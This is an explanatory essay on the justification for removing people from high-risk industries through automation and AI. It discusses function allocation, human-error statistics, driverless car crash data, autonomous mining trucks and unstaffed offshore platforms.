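# Why remove people from high-risk operations? The justification question in safety-critical industries

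## What the question asks and where it comes from

In a high-risk industry, a single failure can cause a major accident, meaning many deaths or severe damage to the environment. Examples include aviation, nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, chemical processing, shipping, mining and the railways. Companies in these industries have automated parts of their work for decades, and some now want to hand over tasks that involve interpretation and choice to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers and regulators then have to work out how to do this safely. In 2022 the sociologist and safety researcher Stian Antonsen argued that the industries must first explain why they should do it at all.

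Antonsen's argument appears in "Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence", a chapter of Laroche, Bieder and Villena-López's *Managing Future Challenges for Safety*. The book came out of a two-day online seminar in November 2020, where a French research foundation brought together academics and practitioners to discuss industrial safety in the 2030s. One question was what form the human contribution to safety might take by then. Antonsen starts from the absence of general AI, a system that could make sense of more or less any situation as a person can. As long as no such system exists, he argues, the drive to reduce the human contribution in high-risk settings needs a justification that weighs the general capabilities of human intelligence as well as the narrow capabilities of AI.

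Narrow capability here means skill at a defined task, under conditions like those for which engineers built and tested the system. An automated system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and situations in which it should work, and test results from inside that domain may be a poor guide to performance outside it. General judgement is the ability to make sense of an unfamiliar situation and act well in it with incomplete information. Antonsen thinks that people have this judgement and that the AI of his day did not, and he bases this view on a longer account of the kinds of intelligence.

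He also complains about the way people usually make the comparison. Someone picks a task that AI does well, such as finding patterns in sensor data, measures a person at the same task and finds the person slower and less accurate. That may be a perfectly good result about that task. It goes wrong when it turns into a claim that AI would be better at running the operation, because the parts of the job that didn't fit the test never entered the comparison. Antonsen accepts the more modest result. Monitoring the condition of equipment is repetitive and may well produce enough data, so software might take over there as long as the work needs no professional judgement. Where the right choice depends on the circumstances of the moment, he finds it much harder to see where the training data would come from. (A comparison that started from the best rescue an experienced crew ever managed would be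 lopsided too, in the other direction.)

The complaint is especially strong in high-risk industries because of how they describe their own safety. According to the opening chapter of the book edited by Laroche and colleagues, the dominant model relies on anticipating everything, writing safe responses in advance and expecting staff to carry them out. In practice, operators do more than follow procedures, and some of what they do escapes the audits that outside oversight depends on. A designer who thinks the procedures fully describe the job will probably conclude that a machine could do it, since machines follow rules very well.

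Antonsen's claim is conditional on machines lacking common-sense intelligence, and that could change. He wrote before large language models came into wide use, and described such intelligence as something nobody had yet invented. If AI systems acquire general judgement, the argument from human judgement becomes much weaker. It's less clear that the demand for reasons would disappear too. In the same chapter, Antonsen raises two other worries that don't depend on AI being narrow: people cannot easily check how a learning system reached a decision, and regulators lack the tools to supervise a system that keeps changing in use.

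### What "removing people" can mean

Ordinary workplace accidents, such as a fall from a ladder or a hand caught in a winch, usually hurt the one or two people doing the job, and they happen often enough for a large company to see a trend. Major accidents, such as a collision, a fire or a blowout, are rare, and their victims may be passengers or neighbours who had no part in the work. A company can operate for decades without a major accident, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Moving workers away from machinery will very likely reduce workplace injuries, because fewer people will be where they could get hurt, but it could either raise or lower the chance of a major accident.

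"Removing people" is also ambiguous. Human involvement covers presence at the hazard, hands-on control of the equipment, and the authority to judge and decide. A company can reduce any one of these without changing the others.

In undersea work, for example, a remotely operated vehicle takes cameras and a mechanical arm down to a wellhead while its pilot sits on a ship. Nobody has to dive, but the pilot still moves the arm and decides what to do when a bolt won't turn. This is remote operation, the control or supervision of equipment by people who are away from the hazard. Anyone arguing for it has to show that the cameras and communication link give the pilot enough information to do the work, but doesn't have to show that AI can exercise judgement.

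People can also lose hands-on control but keep their authority. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". These jobs often belong to standby operators, who monitor an automated system and have to take over when it fails. People can even lose authority without being moved. For example, an emergency shutdown system closes valves when its readings cross a limit, without the control room crew's approval.

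Antonsen calls emergency shutdown systems indispensable, so his question is not an objection to automation itself. An industry might have very good reasons for taking people out of the water but poor reasons for taking decisions away from them. The risk is that a company presents evidence for physically removing people as if it also justified removing their authority to decide.

### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

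Deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines is a much older problem than AI. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, call it function allocation. Accounts of the subject usually begin with *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for a committee of the US National Research Council. Its eleven statements about what people and machines each did better at the time are now known as the Fitts list.

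Fitts and his co-authors judged people better at improvising and using flexible procedures, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general conclusion) and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly to control signals and at repetitive, routine tasks. This division already resembles Antonsen's contrast between general and narrow capabilities. They also judged people better at storing very large amounts of information for long periods, which now looks outdated. They partly expected such changes, since they compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what future machines might do.

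Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side performs it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a scientific theory that captures the most important regularity of automation: a function should go to the machine if the machine surpasses the person at it, and otherwise automation makes no sense. They argue that automation is driven mainly by performance, in which they include precision, power, speed and cost. They also hold that the theory is meant to explain decisions engineers have already made, not to guide new ones. On this reading, the list answers Antonsen's "why" only with a motive. It can be used to predict that a company will automate, but not to judge whether the operation becomes safer, and de Winter and Dodou themselves count safety among the things the model leaves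 out. Other researchers reject the item-by-item comparison of people and machines altogether.

The list treats each function as all or nothing, but later researchers preferred to think in degrees. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. Higher up, it acts without approval and informs the person only if asked. At the top, it decides and acts without involving the person.

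Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea by dividing the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A collision warning system might gather and analyse data without human help but leave the pilot to choose and carry out the manoeuvre. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice was important because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

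The format has since spread widely. The car industry grades driving automation on a scale from SAE, an engineering body. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts five levels for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The levels range from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch.

Antonsen warns that people read such scales, which run from manual work to full automation, as a path that every industry is following and ought to follow. He compares this with a maturity scale, on which a higher score means a more advanced organisation. If more automation is better by definition, nobody needs to ask why an industry should automate. He would prefer to use the scales in design, to think about where automation would be wise and where people do better.

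He adds that the scales rarely distinguish normal operation from unforeseen situations. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows why that distinction matters. The airliner's speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and a highly automated aircraft immediately became a highly manual one, at an altitude where pilots rarely fly by hand. It's hard to assign that flight a single level of automation.

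Antonsen offers the ladder reading as an impression and cites no survey of how companies use the scales, so it is uncertain how common that reading is. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from computer science. He thinks the levels, even with the four functions added, imply that full automation is the goal. He proposes putting automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a high degree of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) explains that the scheme also distinguishes two design mistakes: a lot of automation with too little human control, and a lot of human control with too little automation.

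Still, a scale of autonomy does not require anyone to move up it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* attaches stricter governance to higher levels of autonomy, so a developer who moves up has more to justify. Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### The reasons companies give

If a position on a scale doesn't justify removing people, a company needs another reason. Fairly few reasons come up in practice, but they rest on different factual claims and so need different evidence.

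- Automation will reduce errors, since people get tired, bored and distracted. The company would have to prove that its system prevents more accidents than it causes or lets through, including those that staff used to head off.
- Fewer people will be in danger. Here the company would have to prove that total exposure falls once it counts maintenance crews and others who still visit the site, and that the risk to everyone else does not rise.
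- The operation will cost less. This requires proof that the savings outlast the bill for new equipment, software and specialist staff, and even then the company has proved only a saving.
- There aren't enough qualified staff. The company would have to prove that it cannot recruit or train the people it needs, and that the automated operation is safer than a reduced service with the people it has.
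- Machines respond faster. What needs proof is that reaction time really is what limits safety in the operation, and that quick wrong responses will not cancel the benefit of quick right ones.

The argument that removing operators prevents accidents by removing their errors is harder to prove than it looks. A disturbance is a technical fault or outside event that will cause an accident unless someone or something stops it, and stopping it in time is called recovery. Accident reports record the occasions when recovery failed, so a company that judges operators only by the errors in those reports overlooks the recoveries they would have made. Antonsen also expects failures to shift from operators' errors towards software errors, which are human errors too, but made by other people and usually much earlier.

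The staffing argument has some basis in demographics. The opening chapter of Laroche and colleagues' book describes population change as one of the less uncertain trends facing industry and notes that Japan's professional workforce has already begun to age. This may explain why a company wants to automate now, but it doesn't show that the automated operation would be safe. Stopping or shrinking a dangerous activity is normally also an option, though an expensive one.

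Cost may often be the real motive for removing people, and there is nothing improper about that. But saving money is not evidence about accidents. Under the regulatory test known as an equivalent level of safety, a company must show that a new way of operating is at least as safe as the one it replaces, however much money the change saves. The savings could improve safety if they paid for better maintenance or training, but the company would have to show that it spends the money that way, and its safety case would then rest on the maintenance and training.

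## The case for removal: people cause most accidents and machines can do better

The most familiar argument for removing people from dangerous work starts from the statistic that people play a part in most accidents. Machines don't get tired, drunk or distracted, and at some tasks their measured results are already better than people's. If that is right, lives that machines would have saved are lost every year that people keep doing those tasks.

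The conclusion follows only if these claims hold in the industry concerned, but most of the numbers come from ordinary roads. Driving isn't a high-risk industry in the strict sense, because a car crash rarely kills many people at once. Crashes are common enough for researchers to count, though, so roads offer some of the best measurements of a machine doing a job that people used to do.

### Where the 94% and the 80% come from

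Supporters of driverless cars often claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a short statistical summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From 2005 to 2007, investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene and normally assigned each one a single "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide and estimated that the critical reason lay with the driver in 94% of them (plus or minus 2.2 points), with the vehicle in 2%, and with the road or weather in another 2%.

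The one-reason rule strongly affects the result. Suppose a driver with worn tyres brakes slightly late on a wet road and hits the car in front. The tyres, the rain and the driver all contributed, but the investigator has to choose one, and the late braking probably came last. NHTSA says the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and warns readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault.

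The survey was also better at finding driver errors than mechanical faults. Investigators inspected only the outside of the vehicles, so they could spot a bald tyre but probably not a failing brake cylinder. NHTSA concedes that its vehicle figures may be unrepresentative for this reason.

People who cite the 94% figure rarely mention these cautions. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) points out that organisations have gone on citing it as the share of crashes that drivers cause. One Maine resident, arguing that no data show vehicle safety inspections make roads safer, sent state legislators a copy of NHTSA's summary with a note that drivers cause 94% of crashes, although the investigators behind the figure had never inspected the vehicles in detail.

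Still, the human factors website Visual Expert traces an older version of the claim to a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents. Investigators working almost three decades apart found that drivers played some part in more than nine out of ten crashes. That supports the first step of the argument, as long as it claims only that people play some part in most accidents.

Aviation has a similar but vaguer statistic. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) write that analysis of accident data implicates human error in up to 80% of accidents. "Up to" means 80% is the top of a range, and an error can be implicated without being decisive. The wording also doesn't specify whose error it was, so a mechanic's or an air traffic controller's mistake might count as well as a pilot's. The figure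 therefore doesn't show how many accidents a pilotless aircraft would avoid.

Holbrook and colleagues quote the figure to criticise how others use it. Their example is Uber, which planned to introduce flying taxis and noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths. Uber concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues object that this assumes people make flying less safe, although accident data leave out the cases in which pilots recovered from a problem.

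### Would the accident disappear with the person?

Even a reliable count of human errors would not show what a machine would have done in the same situation, but NHTSA's breakdown of driver errors gives some idea. Recognition errors, such as inattention and distraction, made up 41% of the critical reasons that investigators assigned to drivers, and sleep and similar lapses another 7%. A machine that always watched the road and never dozed would remove those reasons, which account for about 45% of all the crashes in the survey. Another 33% of the drivers' critical reasons were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap. Machines can make those errors too, since an automated car will take a bend too fast if its designers set the speed too high.

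In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, gave an even lower estimate of the likely benefit. It estimated that automated cars would avoid only about a third of crashes if their only advantages over people were perceiving the road better and never becoming incapacitated. To avoid most of the rest, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

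Designers can do that, and a company has stronger reasons to do it than a commuter who is late for work. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. The one-third estimate is a good reason not to expect too much of cars that merely see well, but cautious cars might do better.

The objection that removing the driver doesn't remove human error is harder to answer. Engineers still decide what the software does after a collision, and technicians still maintain the sensors and brakes. Under NHTSA's coding scheme, a crash caused by a programmer's oversight would probably be attributed to the vehicle. The recorded share of human error would then fall even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

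In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made such a mistake in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath the taxi. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), a human driver would likely have stopped, but the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but nobody was in the car to notice that this case was different.

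Defenders of automation can rightly reply that engineers can fix a software error once and update every car in the fleet, whereas a lesson that one driver learns from a crash does very little for other drivers. But until somebody finds the error, every car has it. In an industry where one failure can kill hundreds of people, engineers may find the error only after it causes a disaster.

### Emergency shutdown systems

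Narrow automation has a longer record in process plants, such as refineries and chemical works. Their emergency shutdown systems act on readings such as pressure and temperature without waiting for an operator to notice an alarm, find the right procedure and decide what to do. The Fitts list already included this kind of quick response among the strengths of machines, and plant managers would probably not want to give the job back to operators.

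Shutdown systems work well for reasons that don't hold everywhere. Engineers can define the dangerous condition beforehand, because they know roughly how much pressure a vessel can withstand. They also know how the system should respond, since stopping the plant is usually safer than running it, whatever the fault. An unnecessary shutdown loses production and puts some strain on the equipment, but it seldom hurts anyone.

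An airliner cannot stop in mid-flight, a ship in a storm needs its engines, and a car that halts on a city street may block an ambulance. Shutdown systems are therefore good evidence for giving machines authority over decisions whose right answer engineers can write down in advance, but much weaker evidence for automating decisions that depend on what else is happening at the time.

### Waymo's crash record

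City driving is a more open task, so Waymo's results are stronger evidence. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

To compare those miles with human driving, Waymo calculates a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimates of distance driven in the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. It weights the rate towards the districts where its taxis drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for those not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Waymo's count of its own crashes includes them regardless of fault, and covers injuries to anyone inside or outside its car.

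| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, so they may be off by one or two. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, a standard way to judge how much a count of rare events could vary by chance. They account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for any error in the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it rests on about three crashes. For deaths alone, Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference.

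The advantage depends a lot on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where it would have expected 404 from human drivers. For rear-end collisions, it counted 88 against an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found the largest reduction at intersections in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles. The counts above are Waymo's own later update of that work.

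Waymo's injury crash rate would still be around 74% lower than the human rate without the allowance for unreported crashes. That allowance is easy to challenge because it is a national estimate that raises the human rate by almost half. Removing it would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67.

A more serious weakness was that Waymo's own researchers had done much of the work. In January 2026 Bloomberg answered the question in its headline with "We Don't Know". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but accepted that it would be better if outside evaluators did some of the analyses.

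IIHS did so in July 2026. To address the reporting problem, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, left the human figures as the police had recorded them and cut down the companies' figures instead. They read the incident reports one by one and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same places and years. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

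That is very close to Waymo's own 82%, though the two teams used different methods and studied different periods. They shared some data, because IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage and on the companies' self-reports.

The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other because they count different types of crashes, but any single percentage for "safer than people" depends on both the city and the type of crash.

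Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, which suggests that the cars don't invite such crashes by braking abruptly. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from every company that files them. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Jang cautions that hard braking could distort this ratio but found no sign of it in the data.

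A better objection is that driverless cars are often empty. A taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a comparison of crash severity, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless share to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

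Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This is convincing evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes. Some of the reduction in injuries must still come from having fewer people on board to injure, which is a real benefit but has nothing to do with how well the car drives.

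### Which people should the machine beat?

The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. In separate research, it compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger. Nobody records how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated and compared with Waymo's.

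Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, would instead compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the circumstances. In one case, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A comparison of reaction times might favour the car, but Koopman would ask whether it should already have been driving more cautiously, given the chaotic school drop-off.

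Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. The group Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the Changing Lanes newsletter, rejects the claim. Waymo lists no driverless miles in New York, so the group presumably compared Waymo's record elsewhere with that of New York's drivers. Serious crashes are also so few that one or two more would change the rate considerably. Waymo says that no public data exist for a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

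The choice of benchmark matters even more outside road transport. Airlines select, train and periodically retest their pilots, and nuclear operators do much the same with control room staff. A machine that far outperforms the average motorist might not outperform these professionals. Applying the argument from road statistics to these industries therefore requires a separate comparison with the people the machine would replace.

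Waymo's record also doesn't represent driverless cars in general. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that US companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers that figure. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, another driverless taxi company, but couldn't calculate crash rates without their mileage. A company with good results has more reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's record may well be one of the better ones.

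### Remote staff and the edge of the operating domain

Waymo's cars can also contact a human agent in uncommon or confusing situations, and the agent supplies extra information about the surroundings. Waymo says this remote assistance was part of the design from the beginning and helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry practice. So Waymo has removed the human driver and hands-on control but kept some human judgement at a distance. Because the crash record reflects the work of both the cars and the remote staff, it can't show how the cars would have done alone.

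Remote assistance can come under strain when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets. A single faulty traffic light is a small problem for a remote team, but a power cut across a whole district can affect a large part of the fleet within minutes. A company that hires only enough remote staff for ordinary days may have too few when many cars can't handle the situation themselves.

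A stalled car may never appear in the crash figures. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists other problems that the IIHS comparison leaves out, including cars that blocked emergency vehicles or passed school buses. Waymo points out that a collision counts if another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. The crash figures would still leave out harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

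Waymo also argues that its cars can handle difficult situations, because they drive millions of miles a week, meet such situations all the time, and still crash far less often than people. This argument is strong for common dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is weaker for events so rare that even this fleet has hardly met them, since those barely affect the crash rate. The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall. It is good evidence for those conditions, which are very different from those on a ship's bridge or a drilling rig.

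### The cost of waiting

If machines are already somewhat safer than people, waiting for better ones allows accidents that could have been prevented. Kalra and Groves made this argument in a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They modelled two policies, deploying automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers and holding them back for years until they were much safer. According to Waymo's summary of the result, deploying earlier could prevent more harm.

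Waiting for near-perfect machines can lead to more deaths than adopting machines that are only slightly safer than people. As a simplified example, suppose that human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, that self-driving cars available now would cut this to 90, and that cars available in ten years would cut it to 10. If the region waits, 1,000 people die in those ten years. If it switches now, 900 die, which is 100 fewer, and it can still adopt the better cars when they arrive. Experience with the early cars may also help bring the better ones sooner, in which case waiting would lead to even more avoidable deaths.

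The example assumes that early deployment doesn't delay later progress. Suppose a few shocking crashes turn the public against the technology and delay the better cars by two years. The region then has 90 deaths instead of 10 in each of those years, so it loses 160 lives, more than the 100 that early deployment saved. Something like this can happen to a single company. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, a little over a year after the dragging accident, and California regulators had fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the accident. It is much less clear whether one company's failure slows down a whole technology, and Waymo's growth since then suggests that it doesn't have to.

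Part of the disagreement is about fairness. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. His complaint is reasonable if only the number of deaths matters. But a new system may kill people who would have survived under the old one, and they may never have agreed to the exchange.

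The region could also turn to public transport in the meantime. Streetsblog recommends this, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Waymo replies that society doesn't have to choose, since private investors pay for its cars and safer roads would help its passengers too. Both may be right, but the safety lost by waiting is the difference between the machine and the best available alternative, which may not be current practice.

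This argument assumes that someone knows the machine is safer before deploying it, and proving this takes a long time where accidents are rare. It also assumes that many people are dying now. That is true of roads, but in commercial aviation, Holbrook and colleagues put the probability of being in a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at 2 in 10 million. An airline that replaced its pilots with a system 10% safer would save very few lives in a year, and one that overestimated the safety of its system could lose more lives than that in a single crash.

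## The case for removal: dangerous work should not need people on site

Companies also have a reason to remove people from dangerous work that doesn't depend on human error, which is that an explosion can't kill someone who isn't there. This reason can hold even if the machine does the job no better than a person. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Eight years earlier, 123 people died when the Alexander Kielland, a floating hostel for offshore workers, capsized. If the oil had flowed without anyone living at sea, those people would have been safe on land. The same reasoning applies to miners under loose rock, divers in deep water and technicians who handle plutonium.

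Danger is a reason to move people off a site, but it doesn't settle who should make decisions about the work there. A crew that moves ashore can keep its authority, as the pilot of a remotely operated undersea vehicle does.

The Norwegian energy company Equinor treats the two questions separately. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *AI on human terms*, Equinor's head of human factors, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, welcomes AI that reduces people's exposure to hazardous work. But he wants to keep machine learning out of control systems until the company can document that the technology is reliable and that people can stay in control. Equinor tested a control-room AI assistant with real operators in a simulator, found its decisions too unreliable, and dropped the project.

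### Driverless trucks in open-pit mines

Mining has moved the most people out of vehicles. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The trucks steer and brake themselves along planned routes. Controllers assign the work, open and close roads, and decide when to slow the trucks for wet ground. One controller said that 40 drivers used to think for themselves, but now a single controller looks after 25 trucks on average. The control room may be at the mine or far from it. AMSJ's *Do driverless trucks save lives?* describes one 1,200 kilometres away.

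Mining companies report large safety improvements. According to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*, BHP says that its Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, which uses driverless trucks, has had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the overall rate of truck incidents at Jimblebar fell by more than 90% over the four-year period in which the driverless trucks were introduced.

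*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the study they cite for that fall, also compared the two kinds of truck directly. It found a much smaller difference of about 11%, with 968 incidents per million hours for trucks with drivers and 866 for those without. Both results can be right if incidents became much rarer for every kind of truck, but then removing drivers can't explain the whole fall. Driverless trucks may also be safer than these figures suggest, since they record every slide out of lane and a driver might not report one.

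The exposure argument, though, depends on how many people are put in danger, not on how many incidents occur. Driverless trucks could have just as many incidents as ordinary ones and still hurt far fewer people. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reported a 2019 collision between two driverless trucks. With drivers aboard, it would have put two people in danger. In another case, lightning struck a driverless truck, and the exploding tyre damaged the cab. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that automation avoided a serious incident in this case.

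There is less direct evidence on injuries. Komatsu, which makes driverless trucks, claims in *AHS and Safety* that they have caused no injuries since 2008, but that is advertising. Statewide figures can't show whether the trucks prevent injuries because they cover so much other work. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Safety Performance in the Western Australian mineral industry* (2025) records one death and 591 injuries that led to lost working time in 2023–24. Only 16% of injuries happened in open-pit production and development, compared with 26% in treatment plants, so even perfectly safe trucks would not prevent most mining injuries.

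Some people still work among the driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incidents reported in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle strayed into a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one such collision involving a water cart, a vehicle that sprays the roads to keep dust down. The controller had sent the truck round a loop that was in the control system but not marked on the ground, so the cart's driver didn't know where the truck was going.

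The operators are responding by separating people from the trucks more completely. At Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine, the few crewed trucks work in a different area, and the company is testing a driverless water cart. The head of its Pilbara mines says in Human Progress' *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* that the data clearly show the business is significantly safer. Separation would prevent the most common kind of incident in the Western Australian reports, though mechanics would still have to approach the trucks.

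### Platforms where nobody lives

Offshore companies have run normally unstaffed platforms for decades. Ramboll's *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), a study for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, lists 148 such platforms out of 590 in the UK, 47 out of 156 in the Netherlands, and only 5 out of 99 in Norway. Operators on a staffed host platform can shut the wells down remotely. Crews visit the more complex of these platforms every few weeks and the simplest every six months to two years.

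Many of these platforms never had a resident crew, so it is harder to say who was moved off them. Pat-El, Mol and Drenth (2016) explain in *HSE Engineering of Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* that the main motive in the Dutch and UK sectors is cost, since some fields are too small to pay for a staffed platform. Those platforms have no earlier staffed period with which to compare injuries. The alternative may have been a staffed platform, equipment on the seabed, or leaving the oil where it was.

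A calculation with assumed numbers shows what an operator could gain. Suppose a platform has 20 people aboard all year, and the risk is 3 deaths per 100 million person-hours aboard. Sleeping hours count because an explosion can kill people in their bunks. The operator then sends the residents home and relies on maintenance visits totalling 3,000 person-hours a year. Assume that the risk per hour is ten times as high for visitors, because they spend their time on the more dangerous jobs.

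| | Crew aboard all year | Maintenance visits only |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed hours per year | 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 | 3,000 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 3 | 30 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0053 | 0.0009 |

Expected deaths fall by 83%. This saves one life about every 230 years on one platform, or one every two to three years across a hundred platforms. At that hourly risk, visits would cancel the benefit only if they reached 17,520 hours a year.

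The assumed rate of 3 deaths per 100 million hours is higher than recent worldwide averages. In *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, Vinnem (2023) calculates averages for 2011 to 2021 of 0.66 deaths per 100 million hours from occupational accidents and 0.27 from major accidents. Using their sum, 0.93, would lower both results but leave the percentage saving unchanged, as long as visits were still ten times as risky.

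The total does not show the risk to each worker. If each resident spends a third of the year aboard, 60 people share the 175,200 hours, and each has a yearly risk of death of about 8.8 in 100,000. If ten technicians share the visits, each spends 300 hours there at the higher rate, for a yearly risk of 9 in 100,000. Fewer people die because fewer are exposed, but each technician faces about the same risk as a resident did. A technician who serves several such platforms would face a higher risk.

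Regulators therefore need to decide how much risk to allow for visitors. *Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations* (2021) concludes that no applicable risk criteria exist for unstaffed platforms and that the criteria for staffed platforms are unsuitable.

### Getting there and back

The calculation also leaves out travel, which is a large part of the danger offshore. Vinnem estimates 117 deaths per 100 million hours people spend in helicopters, based on five crashes that killed 57 people between 2006 and 2020.

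Moving a crew ashore cuts flying much less than it cuts time aboard. If the 20 residents change every two weeks, they make about 520 round trips a year. If visitors work ten-hour days and fly home each evening, their 3,000 hours require 300 round trips. With an hour in the air per round trip, flights add about 0.0006 expected deaths a year for the residents and 0.00035 for the visitors, which lowers the overall reduction in expected deaths from 83% to 79%. With five-hour visits, the visitors would make 600 round trips, more than the residents did. Removing the resident crew would still lower the total risk on these numbers, but flying would account for over 40% of the risk that remained.

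An empty platform can be dangerous for people arriving. Aerossurance's *Mind the Handrail!* describes how a helicopter landed on one and the passengers noticed a raised handrail 300 millimetres from the tail rotor. On a platform with people aboard, a landing officer must make sure such rails are down before the aircraft approaches.

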